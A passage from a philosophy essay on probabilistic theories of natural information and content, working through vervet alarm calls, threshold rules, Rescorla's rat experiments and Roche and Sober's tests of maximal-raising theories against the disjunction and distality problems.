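If the vector covers all events, it also covers the signal itself, and the eagle call's highest entry, 2.94 bits, is for the call's own occurrence. Skyrms restricts the vector to states of the world, which removes this entry.

Isaac also cites some empirical support. In 2007 John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy compared several ways of representing words by the words that occur near them in a large body of text, using tasks such as synonym questions from an English examination. The best representation was a vector of log ratios with every negative entry set to zero. Isaac's vector, which keeps the negative entries, did worst. Isaac attributes this to the limited amount of text, in which some words rarely appeared together only by chance. That may be right, but the successful version omits everything that a word makes less likely. The results also concern what words indicate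 about other words, and Isaac does not claim that this is their full conventional meaning.

### Who chooses the partition

A profile is a single content only once someone has chosen the source partition. In the four-state case, suppose we merge the three unlikely states into one condition, "not B". Its prior is 0.75 and its posterior is 0.20, so its entry is log₂(0.20 / 0.75), or −1.91. The vector for the same signal is now

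(1.68, −1.91).

The entry for B stays the same, because the probability of B does not depend on how we group the other states. But we could also merge A with B, and C with D, which gives the vector (0.80, −1.94). This vector does not show that B was the likely state. There are 14 ways to divide four states into at least two groups, including the original division into four, and each gives its own vector.

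Merging can even remove the content. Suppose another signal changes the four probabilities to 0.40, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25. If we merge A with B, the merged condition has a probability of 0.5 both before and after the signal, and all three entries are zero. Scarantino holds that a signal has no content with respect to a source if it changes no probabilities at that source. This signal therefore has content only if we distinguish A from B.

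When a modeller has fixed the list of states in a formal model, we can respond by using the finest partition, since the coarser profiles all follow from it. In nature, there is no finest partition because we can always divide conditions further.

Perhaps we should stop dividing when it no longer adds information. We could decide when that is using Skyrms's measure, the average of the entries weighted by their posteriors. For the four-state signal, this average is 0.962 bits. It falls only to 0.961 if we merge the three unlikely states, but to 0.443 if we pair A with B and C with D. On this measure, ignoring the differences between A, C and D loses little information, while failing to distinguish B from A loses more than half. Irrelevant divisions add nothing. If we divide each of the vervets' three conditions by the toss of a distant coin, the vector becomes (2.72, 2.72, 1.16, 1.16, −2.75,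 −2.75), but the average does not change.

However, many divisions add information. If vervets call more readily at eagles that are close, we should divide eagles by distance, and then perhaps by height, speed and the brightness of the sky behind them. Under the rule, we would continue until no further fact made any difference to the call, which would give a content much more detailed than any ethologist ascribes. The rule also favours causes close to the signal. The average is 1.72 bits for the partition into eagle, vulture and neither, but 2.43 bits for the partition into retinal pattern and no retinal pattern, so by this measure of information the call would be about the caller's retina.

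Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, calls the lack of a principled choice the *partition problem*. He says modellers usually treat choosing the states as part of their craft, but a theory of content has to justify the choice. Vervets sometimes give their leopard call for cheetahs. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, the call is ambiguous between them, but if "large feline predator" is a single state, the call fits it well. Birch suggests that two states might count as one if they have the same consequences for the animals' success in all circumstances. This would remove the coin. But he points out that success in nature depends on very fine differences in the environment, so the partition would probably still be too fine.

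Scarantino makes information relative to background data, which settles part of the matter. The data determine the priors and can remove possibilities, as in the shell game, but they do not determine how finely to divide the possibilities that remain. Given the same data, we can ask whether the nut is under shell 4 or somewhere else, or which shell it is under, and the possible answers to both questions have definite probabilities.

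We could also require the partition to consist of the distinctions the receiver itself draws. That would fit Scarantino's advice to explain an animal's behaviour by the data available to it. But if drawing a distinction means *representing* a leopard as different from a cheetah, we already need a theory of representation to say what information the call carries. This is circular if we hope to explain representation in terms of information, though it may be acceptable if we only want to describe the information available to a particular animal. To avoid the circle, we would have to describe the animal's distinctions in some other way, for example by differences in its behaviour.

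### Tautologies and falsehoods

A vector is not a proposition, as the content of a belief that an eagle is near would be, but Skyrms gives a rule for deriving one from it. A signal's propositional content is the disjunction of all the states that the signal does not rule out. In an example of Birch's, a signal over four states has the vector (1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞). The −∞ entries mean that the signal rules out the last two states, so its propositional content is that the first or the second obtains.

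The eagle call rules out nothing, since vervets sometimes give it for vultures and sometimes when there is no large bird near. Applied to the call, the rule gives "an eagle is near, or a vulture is near, or neither is". This is always true, so the call's propositional content is only that some state obtains. Making the call more reliable does not help unless it becomes perfect. If 999 calls in 1,000 were for eagles and the other was for a vulture, the content would be "an eagle or a vulture is near", which leaves out that an eagle is far more likely.

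Birch describes such cases slightly differently. He takes Skyrms to ascribe propositional content only when a signal rules something out, so a noisy signal has none. Either way, the signal has no informative propositional content. Its vector is still informative, so the charge of tautology does not affect Skyrms's broader notion of content. Isaac would stop there, because he sees no good reason to require content to be propositional.

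Birch argues that even when Skyrms's rule yields an informative proposition, that proposition can never be false. A signal's content excludes a state only if the signal gives that state a probability of zero. Since Skyrms identifies probability with relative frequency, animals never send the signal in a state its content excludes. But they would have to do so for the content to be false. If a vervet gives the eagle call even once when there is no eagle, then "an eagle is near" cannot be the call's content.

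Isaac accepts a similar result for the vector. Smoke from damp grass correctly indicates that fire is more probable, even if nothing is burning, because the increase depends on how often smoke and fire occur together in general. He does see one possible source of error, since the vector presupposes that the probabilities are stable. If eagles disappeared from the vervets' range, the change in probability that the call used to convey would no longer match the world, and the call might then misrepresent it. Isaac leaves the details to future work. But a theory of belief most needs to explain a different kind of error, such as that of a monkey that hides from a nonexistent eagle when the statistics of eagles and calls have not changed.

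Birch's repair uses evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population when success depends on what others do. In a signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver chooses an action in response. A *separating equilibrium* is a stable point in the population's evolution at which each state has its own signal, which senders use only in that state. Birch proposes that a signal's propositional content depends on the information it *would* carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual state. At that equilibrium, the signal rules out every state but one. Senders in the actual population may still use it in other states, and its content is then false.

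His main example is the biologist John Maynard Smith's Philip Sidney game. The sender is either needy or healthy and may ask for water, at some cost to itself. The donor decides whether to give any. With certain costs and benefits, the population settles into a mix in which needy senders always ask and healthy ones sometimes do. Suppose half of all senders are needy and healthy ones ask 40% of the time. A request then raises the probability that the sender is needy from 0.5 to 0.71. It rules out neither state, so under Skyrms's rule its content is only "the sender is needy or healthy".

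There is no separating equilibrium with these costs and benefits, so Birch considers the smallest change to them that would create one. With biologically plausible figures, this usually leads to an equilibrium at which only needy senders ask. The content of a request is therefore that the sender is needy, and a healthy sender's request is false. This matches biologists' informal description of the game, in which healthy senders "lie". Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao similarly hold in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that talk of false signals in such models relies on a richer notion than informational content, though they define that notion in terms of function.

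Birch admits that his proposal often gives no definite answer. In one of his cases there are 100 states and 99 signals. Ninety-eight of the signals each indicate one state with perfect reliability, and the last indicates that one of the two remaining states obtains. A separating equilibrium would need another signal, but nothing determines which of the two states the new signal would indicate. So there is no single nearest equilibrium, and on a strict reading none of the signals has a propositional content, including the 98 reliable ones.

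The proposal also inherits the partition problem. Suppose the vervets can only call or stay silent when they see a large bird. With three states ("eagle", "vulture" and "neither") and two signals, no separating equilibrium is possible, so we have to merge two of the states. If we merge "vulture" with "neither", then at a separating equilibrium where vervets call only for eagles, the call would mean "an eagle is near", and about 34% of actual calls are false. If we merge "eagle" with "vulture", it would mean "a large soaring bird is near", and only about 12% are false. Birch's account determines which calls are false once we have chosen a partition, but he has no rule for choosing one.

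## Setting a threshold

A simple way to reduce the surplus is to ignore small increases in probability. Photoreceptor activity that only slightly raises the probability that the shops are open would then carry no information about the shops.

Dretske's definition already contained a threshold, a probability of 1. Scarantino explains this with a distinction Rudolf Carnap drew in 1950. When we say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, we may mean that the hypothesis is very probable given the evidence, or only that it is more probable than before. Dretske required both, with "very probable" set at 1. The obvious repair is to lower this threshold to a probability that real signals can reach, or to require a minimum increase in probability.

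### Three thresholds for one call

The table below applies four such rules to the vervets' eagle call, using the figures from the alarm-call table. It assumes that eagles appear and monkeys call equally often on every day of the week.

| Condition | Posterior at least 0.8 | Posterior at least 0.6 | Difference at least 0.6 | Ratio at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | fails (0.657) | passes | fails (0.557) | passes (6.57) |
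| Eagle or vulture | passes (0.881) | passes | passes (0.681) | fails (4.40) |
| Retinal pattern | passes (0.933) | passes | passes (0.805) | passes (7.29) |
| Eagle, and it is Tuesday | fails (0.094) | fails | fails (0.080) | passes (6.57) |
| No vulture | fails (0.776) | passes | fails (−0.124) | fails (0.86) |

With a minimum posterior of 0.8, the call carries the information that an eagle or a vulture is near, but not that an eagle is. Lowering the minimum to 0.6 adds the information that an eagle is near and keeps the disjunction. If X entails Y, the posterior of Y is at least as high as that of X, so at any threshold, whatever follows from a passing condition also passes. Raising the threshold therefore removes the more informative conditions first. At 0.6, "no vulture" also passes, although the call makes it less likely.

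A posterior threshold below 1 also blocks two inferences that Dretske's definition allows. In the four-state case, the signal gives state B a probability of 0.8. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. "Not A" and "not C" each have a posterior of 0.93, and "not D" has a posterior of 0.94, so the signal carries each of these three pieces of information. Yet it does not carry the information that the source is in B, the only state left.

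The other inference goes from each link in a chain to the whole chain. With a threshold of 0.7, the call carries information about the retinal pattern (0.933), and the pattern carries information about the eagle (0.703), but the call carries none about the eagle (0.657). Dretske thought that information should survive being passed on, and he called this the xerox principle. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and Information* (1983), replied that information decays along a chain, and that we should expect this in the real world. The reply works well if information comes in degrees. But with a threshold, the small drop from 0.703 to 0.657 removes the information about the eagle entirely.

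A threshold on the difference also favours disjunctions of mutually exclusive conditions, because their differences add up. It limits some irrelevant additions, since combining "an eagle is near" with a coin toss result using "and" or "or" halves the difference. However, adding a nearly certain condition with "and" barely reduces it. The difference is 0.557 for "an eagle is near" and 0.555 for "an eagle is near and it is not New Year's Day".

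The ratio is the only one of the three measures on which "eagle" can pass while "eagle or vulture" fails. The ratio for a disjunction of mutually exclusive conditions is an average of their ratios, weighted by their priors, so the vulture's low ratio lowers the average. But adding an irrelevant fact leaves the ratio unchanged, as the derivation for irrelevant conjunctions showed. "An eagle is near and it is Tuesday" therefore passes, although it is false after nine calls in ten, and every other irrelevant conjunction passes too, however improbable.

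No ratio threshold can admit the eagle while excluding the retinal pattern. The ratio for a condition is the probability of the call given that condition, divided by the overall probability of the call. Since the eagle affects the call only through the pattern, the probability of a call given an eagle is a weighted average of its probabilities with the pattern (0.95) and without it (0.01). That average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so the pattern's ratio is at least as high as the eagle's whenever the pattern makes the call more likely.

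### Combining thresholds

The probability-raising definition closest to Dretske's requires a signal to raise a proposition's probability and to make it high. This excludes "no vulture" and everything else whose probability the call does not raise. But it admits "eagle or vulture", which rises from 0.2 to 0.881, and "an eagle is near or it is not New Year's Day", which rises only from 0.9975 to 0.9991. If the minimum posterior is 0.8, it also admits "an eagle is near or a distant coin lands heads", which rises from 0.55 to 0.828, but excludes "an eagle is near".

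A better combination is a posterior of at least 0.6 and a ratio of at least 5. The ratio requirement excludes "eagle or vulture" and the posterior requirement excludes the Tuesday conjunction, leaving only the eagle and the retinal pattern from the table. The pattern scores higher than the eagle on all three measures, so it meets any minimums that the eagle meets. Some odd disjunctions also pass. "An eagle is near or it is the first day of the month" has a posterior of 0.668 and a ratio of 5.16, because the first of the month is too rare to pull the average below 5.

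Roche and Sober reach a similar conclusion about theories that identify a state's content by a conditional probability of 1. They say that requiring only a high probability does not help these theories solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem.

### Where to draw the line

Roche and Sober also object that any such minimum would be arbitrary, since there is no reason to set it at 0.95 and not 0.949. One could reply that "high" is vague, like "tall", and that we can call people tall without knowing the exact height at which tallness begins. I think this is a fair answer about 0.949, but the vagueness of "high" gives no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.8, or 0.8 to 0.6, and that choice decides whether the vervets' call is about eagles at all.

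Base rates make it harder to choose a threshold. Suppose vervets in three territories see and call in exactly the same way. Vultures are nearby a tenth of the time in each territory, but eagles are much more common in some than in others.

| How often an eagle is near | Posterior | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.156 | 0.146 | 15.6 |
| 10% of the time | 0.657 | 0.557 | 6.57 |
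| 50% of the time | 0.921 | 0.421 | 1.84 |

As eagles become more common, the posterior rises and the ratio falls. With a minimum posterior of 0.6, the call counts as informative about eagles in the second and third territories, while with a minimum ratio of 5, it counts as informative in the first and second. The call is most trustworthy in the third territory, but no call there could have a ratio of 5, because the posterior would have to be 2.5.

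The opposite problem arises with rare conditions. In Stegmann's earlier example, the probability rises from 0.03 to 0.3, which would pass a minimum ratio of 5 but leaves the condition unlikely. In another of his cases, it rises from 0.05 to 0.45, so an animal that predicts the condition whenever it perceives the signal will be wrong 55% of the time. He concludes that a large increase does not justify a prediction under reliabilism, the view that beliefs are justified when they come from processes that mostly produce true beliefs. The signal still gives the prediction some support, since it makes the condition more likely.

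### A threshold set by use

In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), the philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed a threshold that does not require choosing a number. Stegmann quotes her as saying that the correlation between a sign and a condition must be "strong enough to have actually influenced sign use", whether through natural selection or learning. If vervets evolved to hide when they heard the call because it correlated with eagles, that correlation was strong enough, whatever its value.

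Even a weak correlation could meet this test. Shea (2008), reviewing the book, points out that failing to avoid a predator is so harmful that animals do better to act on signs that merely raise the probability of one. It also matters where a correlation is measured, because the same call has different posteriors in different territories. Shea explains that Millikan counts cases within the region and period in which the reason for the correlation persists. For example, a certain face will still indicate your mother next year because people's faces change slowly.

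The drawback of Millikan's answer is that it makes information depend on users. Stegmann notes that Millikan wrote of correlations that *have* influenced use, not of those that could. Read literally, this means that tree rings only correlated with a tree's age, and carried no information about it, until some creature used the correlation. Stegmann observes that this departs significantly from the usual idea of natural information, although it fits Millikan's later work. By 2013 she no longer considered natural information an objective commodity and described it as an *affordance*, an opportunity that the environment offers to a particular animal.

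### What rats learn from

If use sets the threshold, experiments on learning should help to locate it. For *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) trained 80 rats to press a lever for food and then, with the lever out of reach, exposed them to tones and shocks. (The tone was the "CS", or conditioned stimulus.) He divided the rats into ten groups, which differed in the probability of a shock during two minutes with the tone and during two minutes without it. Later he played the tone while the rats were pressing the lever again and measured their fear by how much they slowed down.

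As already described, rats learn little or nothing from a tone that does not make a shock more likely. Two of the ten groups provide the strongest evidence against a minimum posterior. Rats whose probability of a shock was 0.1 during the tone and 0 without it showed considerably more fear than rats whose probability was 0.4 in both cases. No minimum posterior can fit this result, because it would have to admit 0.1 and exclude 0.4.

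A smaller experiment with 24 rats ruled out the total number of shocks as the explanation. One group received shocks only during tones, and another received the same average number at random times. Only the first group learned to fear the tone.

The ratio does not predict the rats' fear very well either. Tones took up a fifth of each session, so for every group shocked only during tones, a shock was five times as likely in a tone interval as in a randomly chosen one, whether its probability during the tone was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. Yet Rescorla found that fear increased with that probability. The difference between posterior and prior also increases, from 0.08 to 0.16 to 0.32. This is some evidence that animals are sensitive to the difference, though the strength of a rat's fear need not match the amount of information in the tone. Fear also increased gradually, with no sign of a cutoff.

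Other findings suggest that no single threshold would suit all animals and signals. Stegmann describes quails that received a mild poison after drinking. Those that drank blue water learned to avoid it, but those that drank flavoured, colourless water did not learn to avoid the flavour. Rats readily connect illness with a taste, but not with a noise or a flashing light. A correlation of a given strength may therefore affect how a quail uses colour but not how it uses flavour.

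An animal can start to treat one thing as a sign of another even when the two are not correlated. A rat that eats a food once and then falls ill may avoid that food afterwards, and Stegmann cites a 1964 experiment in which this happened even though X-rays had caused the illness. We therefore cannot infer a strong correlation from such a change in behaviour. Millikan can still say that the food carried no information about illness, because she requires a correlation that holds for a reason.

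### Costs and benefits

We can derive a threshold by asking when an animal should act on a signal. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Web Topics*, a supplement to a textbook on animal communication, gives the example of a thirsty spider monkey. The monkey can climb down to drink or stay in its tree, and a jaguar or ocelot may or may not be waiting below, so there are four outcomes to compare.

For a vervet, the choice is between hiding and continuing to feed. Let the *benefit* be what the monkey gains by hiding when an eagle is near, compared with continuing to feed. Let the *cost* be what it loses by hiding when no eagle is near. On average, hiding pays if

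posterior × benefit > (1 − posterior) × cost,

which is equivalent to

posterior > cost / (cost + benefit).

If the benefit is 19 times the cost, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The probability of an eagle is 0.657 after a call and about 0.017 when no monkey calls, so the vervet should hide in the first case and feed in the second. With these payoffs, an animal should also respond to Stegmann's increase from 0.03 to 0.3, because the probability crosses the threshold even though the condition remains unlikely.

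The call can guide a vervet's decision only if the threshold lies between 0.017 and 0.657. Below that range, the monkey should hide even when it hears nothing, and above it, the monkey should ignore the call. For the call to be useful, then, the benefit of hiding from an eagle must be between about half and 59 times the loss from a false alarm.

This threshold is not arbitrary, but it depends on what the animal can do and how bad its mistakes would be, not on probabilities alone. An adult elephant gains nothing by hiding from eagles, so its threshold is 1, and the probability of an eagle given the call is lower than that. If this threshold determined what information the call carries, the same call would carry information about eagles for a vervet but not for an elephant with the same evidence. Anyone who holds that natural information exists whether or not an animal uses it must reject that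 result.

The calculation also doesn't determine which condition the call is about. Suppose we describe the vervet's situation in terms of large soaring birds instead of eagles. After a call, about 75% of these birds are eagles. With the cost set at 1 and the benefit at 19, hiding when a large soaring bird is near gains an average of 13.9. This gives a threshold of 0.067, far below the 0.881 probability that such a bird is near after a call. The expected gain from hiding is 12.1 on either description, so the monkey should hide in both cases. Consumer-based theories of content, which start from what the users of a signal do with it, therefore need more than a payoff threshold to decide between the two descriptions.

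## Choosing the condition that is raised the most

Under the rule of *maximal raising*, a signal's content is the single condition with which it has the strongest probabilistic link. The rule compares conditions with one another, so it doesn't need a threshold, but it does need a measure of how strong each link is.

### Three versions of the rule

Usher (2001), in *A statistical referential theory of content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it on a particular occasion. Artiga and Sebastián state his theory as two inequalities. A state R represents a condition X exactly when

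P(R | X) > P(R | Y) for every other condition Y, and

P(X | R) > P(X | Q) for every other representation Q.

The first inequality compares conditions. Suppose a group of neurons responds to dogs and, less reliably, to wolves and fat cats. Dogs satisfy the first inequality because they are the most likely to activate the group. The second inequality compares representations. Suppose a second group of neurons responds to all mammals, and to dogs most of all. This second group does not represent dogs, because a dog is more probable when the first group is active than when the second is.

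Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, derive both inequalities from the mutual information between two events, which is the logarithm of P(R | X) / P(R). When we compare two conditions for the same state, P(R) cancels, leaving P(R | X) and P(R | Y). I will call P(R | X) the *likelihood* of X. The condition with the highest ratio of posterior to prior is therefore the one with the highest likelihood.

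Choosing the condition that is raised the most works well for the partition "eagle, vulture, neither". The likelihoods are 0.856 for an eagle, 0.292 for a vulture and 0.019 for neither, so the vervets' call represents an eagle, provided that an eagle is also more probable after this call than after any other. A call given for a vulture is then false, which Dretske's condition could not allow.

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, defends a similar view, which he calls the *statistical dependence hypothesis*. On this view, a neuron represents the causally related events on which its responses depend most strongly across all stimulus conditions. He writes that neural responses are "about what they are the best at being about". The events must be causally related because statistical dependence alone can pick out the wrong thing. If two people look at the same cat, the brain state of each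 may depend more strongly on the other's brain state than on the cat. But no energy passes between the two brains, so neither brain state represents the other.

Eliasmith's theory also allows for error. The firing of H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system, depends most strongly on the speed of horizontal motion. If an experimenter flashes several stationary lights in quick succession, the neuron fires as though something had moved. On this occasion the neuron refers to the lights, but it still means that something is moving at a certain speed, because its firing depends most on that speed across all conditions.

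Eliasmith's *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* (2005) adds that neuroscientists usually measure only one side of this dependence. They present a known stimulus and record how probable each response is, which he calls the observer's perspective. The animal has only the response and must infer the stimulus. Bayes's rule gives the probability of each stimulus given the response, but only if we also know how often each stimulus occurs, and experimenters can't learn that by presenting the same few stimuli repeatedly. The two perspectives can give very different descriptions. For the H1 neuron, the expected number of spikes is an S-shaped function of speed, whereas the best estimate of speed is a nearly linear function of the number of spikes.

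The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed a simpler version in 1999. As Artiga and Sebastián describe it, a mental term represents the natural kind, such as a species, whose members are most efficient in causing the term to occur. This is Usher's first inequality with the candidates restricted to natural kinds.

### The disjunction and distality tests

Roche and Sober ask whether any theory of this general type could succeed. They consider theories of perceptual belief that use only a list of conditions that can cause a state and the probabilities that connect those conditions with it. They set two very lenient tests. A theory passes if it selects the right condition for even one set of probabilities of the right form.

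In the disjunction test, the candidates are X, Y, and "X or Y". The probabilities must meet three requirements:

- X and Y are never true together.
- "X or Y" is not certain.
- The state sometimes occurs with X and sometimes with Y.

A theory passes if, for some probabilities like these, it implies that the state means X and neither of the other two. The state is then false whenever it occurs with Y.

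The distality test uses a causal chain in which a distal cause D produces X, X produces a nearer cause N, and N produces the state R. Each event raises the probability of all the later ones. Each intermediate event screens off the events before it from those after it, so X affects R only through N. A theory passes if, for some probabilities that meet these conditions, it implies that R means X and neither D nor N.

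Roche and Sober call the task of passing both tests the *hard problem*. It is less demanding than it sounds, because a theory can use different probabilities for each test. The alarm call is a harder case, because "eagle" has to be raised more than both "eagle or vulture" and the retinal pattern under the same probabilities.

### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober test the following eight theories. In the table, Y stands for any rival candidate.

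| Theory | R means X exactly when | Disjunction test | Distality test | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | P(X given R) = 1 | fails | fails | fails |
| T2 | P(R given X) = 1 | passes | fails | fails |
| T3 | P(X given R) > P(X) | passes | fails | fails |
| T4 | P(R given X) > P(R) | passes | fails | fails |
| T5 | P(X given R) > P(Y given R) for every Y | fails | passes | fails |
| T6 | P(R given X) > P(R given Y) for every Y | passes | fails | fails |
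| T7 | P(X given R) − P(X) > P(Y given R) − P(Y) for every Y | passes | fails | fails |
| T8 | P(R given X) − P(R) > P(R given Y) − P(R) for every Y | passes | fails | fails |

T1 resembles Dretske's theory. T3 is simple probability raising, and T4 is equivalent to it because probability raising is symmetric, so Roche and Sober count the two as one theory. T6 is Rupert's theory without the restriction to natural kinds. T6 also covers Usher's first inequality and any rule that selects the highest ratio.

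The passes in the disjunction column don't cover every disjunction. To show that T2, T3, T6, T7 and T8 pass, Roche and Sober use the case described earlier, in which a signal raises the probability of X but lowers that of Y. The state has a probability of 1 given X, 0.149 given Y and about 0.45 overall. The vervets' call, however, raises the probability of both birds. T3 then accepts "eagle", "vulture" and "eagle or vulture" alike, and T7 prefers the disjunction to "eagle".

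A theory that fails one test might do better when combined with a theory that passes it. Roche and Sober therefore build hybrids by joining the conditions of two or more theories, either all with "and" or all with "or". Seven theories have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, 120 of which contain at least two theories, so there are 120 hybrids with "and" and 120 with "or".

None of the 240 solves the hard problem. A hybrid with "and" requires everything that its parts require:

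- If it includes T5, it can never select X in the disjunction test, because "X or Y" has a higher posterior.
- If it includes T2, T6, T7 or T8, it can never select X in the distality test, because N always scores higher.
- The only other combination is T1 with T3, and T1 requires a certainty that is impossible if the state is ever false.

A hybrid with "or" accepts anything that one of its parts accepts:

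- If it includes T5, it accepts "X or Y".
- If it includes T3, T6, T7 or T8, it accepts N.
- The only other combination is T1 with T2. In a causal chain, X never satisfies T2, and it satisfies T1 only if N does too.

The count of 240 is too high. Roche and Sober treat T6 and T8 as different theories, but T8's inequality is T6's with P(R) subtracted from both sides, so the two are equivalent. That leaves six distinct basic theories and at most 57 hybrids of each kind. This does not affect the main result.

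### Why weak conditions and near causes win

Two short proofs explain most of the table, and the first concerns posteriors. If X and Y are never true together, the posterior of "X or Y" is the sum of their posteriors, so it is higher than the posterior of X as long as the state sometimes occurs when Y is true. Choosing the condition with the highest posterior therefore favours weak conditions. If the list of candidates were unrestricted, it would favour a tautology, whose posterior is always 1.

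The second proof uses likelihoods to generalise the earlier comparison between the eagle and the retinal pattern. If X affects the state R only through the nearer cause N, the likelihood of X, P(R | X), is a weighted average of P(R | N) and P(R | not-N). Since N makes R more probable, this average is below P(R | N) if X sometimes occurs without N. Choosing the condition with the highest likelihood therefore favours the nearest cause.

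T7 compares differences between posterior and prior, but the result is the same. The rule that gave the increase for the running hyrax also applies here:

P(X | R) − P(X) = [P(X | N) − P(X | not-N)] × [P(N | R) − P(N)].

The first factor is at most 1, so the increase for X cannot be larger than the increase for N. The eagle's increase is 0.692 × 0.805 = 0.557.

T5 passes the distality test only because it favors weak conditions. In the case Roche and Sober use, N never occurs without X, but X occurs without N about 40% of the time, so X has the higher posterior (0.676, compared with 0.632 for N and 0.637 for D). In the vervet case, by contrast, the retinal pattern sometimes occurs without an eagle, and T5 selects the pattern.

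The next table gives the scores for the alarm call on five measures. The last two come from theories that Roche and Sober consider later.

| Condition | Posterior | Likelihood | Difference | Correlation | Difference of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.657 | 0.856 | 0.557 | 0.72 | 0.421 |
| Eagle or vulture | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.681 | 0.66 | 0.736 |
| Retinal pattern | 0.933 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.93 | 0.854 |

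The retinal pattern scores highest on every measure. Among the other conditions, "eagle" scores highest on likelihood and correlation, but "eagle or vulture" scores highest on the other three measures.

### Three responses

Roche and Sober's first response is to weaken the theories. Each of T1 to T8 gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a state to mean X. If we treat the condition as only sufficient, the theory can't rule out any candidate, so it fails both tests. If we treat it as only necessary, the theory can still rule out candidates, and when only one remains, that one must be the content. But these necessary-only versions pass and fail the same tests as the originals in the table of eight theories.

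The second response is to change the measure. Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, have used "correlation" for a high conditional probability, which makes the correlation with "X or Y" automatically better than the correlation with X. Statisticians normally mean a measure such as Pearson's coefficient, which, applied to conditions, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive only if the signal raises the probability of the condition. A condition whose probability falls from 0.999 to 0.990 has a negative correlation with the signal, although its posterior probability is very high. Choosing the condition with the highest coefficient passes the disjunction test but fails the distality test, because N always has a higher coefficient than X.

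Mutual information in the standard sense of information theory does no better. It is an average over all combinations of signal or no signal with the members of a source partition. Roche and Sober suggest first selecting the partition that shares the most information with the signal and then selecting its member with the highest ratio. This rule also passes the disjunction test. But the *data processing inequality* is a theorem that no later stage of a chain can carry more information about an early stage than an intermediate stage does. Applied in reverse, it implies that the state shares at least as much information with N as with X. The vervets' call shares 0.45 bits with the partition "pattern or no pattern", but only 0.24 bits with "eagle or no eagle". The first step therefore selects the wrong partition, and the second step can only choose a member of that partition.

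The third response, which Roche and Sober find more promising, is to look for an unusual measure of how strongly a signal supports a condition. Many familiar measures share a property that makes T7 fail. If a signal is more probable with one condition than with another, and also less probable without the first than without the second, these measures give the first condition a higher score. In a causal chain, N always stands in this relation to X. A measure that lets X win must therefore lack the property, as this one does:

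P(X | R)² − P(X)².

Roche and Sober call the resulting theory T11, and it passes both tests. In their example of a chain, the state raises the probability of N from 0.151 to 0.632 and that of X from 0.252 to 0.676. The ordinary difference is larger for N (0.481 versus 0.424), but the difference of squares is larger for X (0.393 versus 0.377) because squaring gives more weight to an increase between higher probabilities.

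They do not recommend T11 as a theory of content. They ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them, and they show that T11 fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test in which both X and Y make the state more probable. The proof takes one line of algebra. The score for "X or Y" is the score for X, plus the score for Y, plus

2 × [P(X | R) × P(Y | R) − P(X) × P(Y)].

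If the state raises the probability of both X and Y, all three terms are positive, so the disjunction always scores higher than X. Roche and Sober take T11 to show only that some purely probabilistic theory can solve the hard problem, and they compare the search for a better one to a scientific research programme that has not yet solved all its problems. However, the stricter test applies to the ordinary case. A monkey mistakes a vulture for an eagle because vultures also tend to produce the retinal pattern, so they too make the call more probable.

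### Representing the wrong link in the chain

Artiga and Sebastián call this bias towards near causes the *wrong distality attribution problem*. The theory gives a definite content, but the wrong one. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that most neuroscientists think represents faces. Visual signals pass through the thalamus, another part of the brain, before they reach this area. The activity of its neurons is therefore likely to depend more strongly on activity in the thalamus than on faces, so maximal raising implies that the neurons represent the thalamus. Excluding brain states from the possible contents would not solve the problem, because "something that looks like a face" would probably still be raised more than "a face".

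Roche and Sober point out that Artiga and Sebastián do not prove that near causes have the stronger link, but the argument about weighted averages proves it for chains with screening off. That argument also applies to Usher's full theory, because his second inequality compares rival representations, so a condition that has failed the first inequality cannot qualify by meeting the second.

Sebastián and Artiga give a related example. When you see a red object moving towards you, separate parts of the visual system process its colour and its motion, and a later state, R, combines the two. They argue that R depends at least as strongly on the earlier motion state as on the red moving object, so Usher's theory would make R a representation of another representation. But the motion state also occurs when a blue object moves. If only one moving object in ten is red, the motion state will usually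 occur without R, and the red moving object will predict R better. However, the colour and motion states *together* predict R at least as well as the object does, if the object affects R only through them.

Eliasmith saw that his hypothesis led to what he called "a kind of solipsism", in which brain states represent only other brain states. He therefore added that a state does not refer to anything whose dependence with it is due to a computation inside the system. This rules out the thalamus, but it allows someone who watches a live scan of their own brain to think about a neural state on the screen. Artiga and Sebastián have three objections:

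- The rule does not exclude photons or things that merely look like faces, since these are outside the brain.
- It excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.
- If computations are operations on representations, as many people think, we must already know what is a representation before we can apply the rule.

Eliasmith argues separately that photons are not what you represent when you see a dog. No particular photon is a good candidate, because your brain state continues after the photon has gone. The whole set of photons that reach the eye from the dog is a better candidate, but he rejects it for three reasons. The dog is a much simpler thing to refer to. You can also hear, smell and touch a dog, so photons account for only part of the dependence. And you go on to ascribe properties to what you represent, such as being vicious, that a set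 of photons cannot have.

The point about the other senses suggests a way to favor distant causes. A dog affects the brain by many routes, so perhaps no single near cause has as strong a link as the dog. An anonymous referee made a similar suggestion to Roche and Sober about retinal states. To test it on the alarm call, suppose the retinal pattern divides into ten equally common variants, perhaps for different angles of view, and each affects the call exactly as the original pattern did. Each variant has a posterior of about 0.093 and a difference of about 0.08, so the eagle now scores higher than every variant on both measures. But each variant still has a likelihood of 0.95, compared with the eagle's 0.856, so the suggestion does not help Usher or anyone else who relies on likelihoods or ratios. And as Roche and Sober reply to the referee, the variants can still be combined into one condition.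 "One of the ten variants occurs" is the original retinal pattern, which scores highest on every measure.

To exclude that disjunction, we would need a reason to prefer "eagle" that is independent of the strength of the probabilistic link. Eliasmith's appeals to simplicity and to how the brain uses a state are such reasons.

### Bees and droneflies

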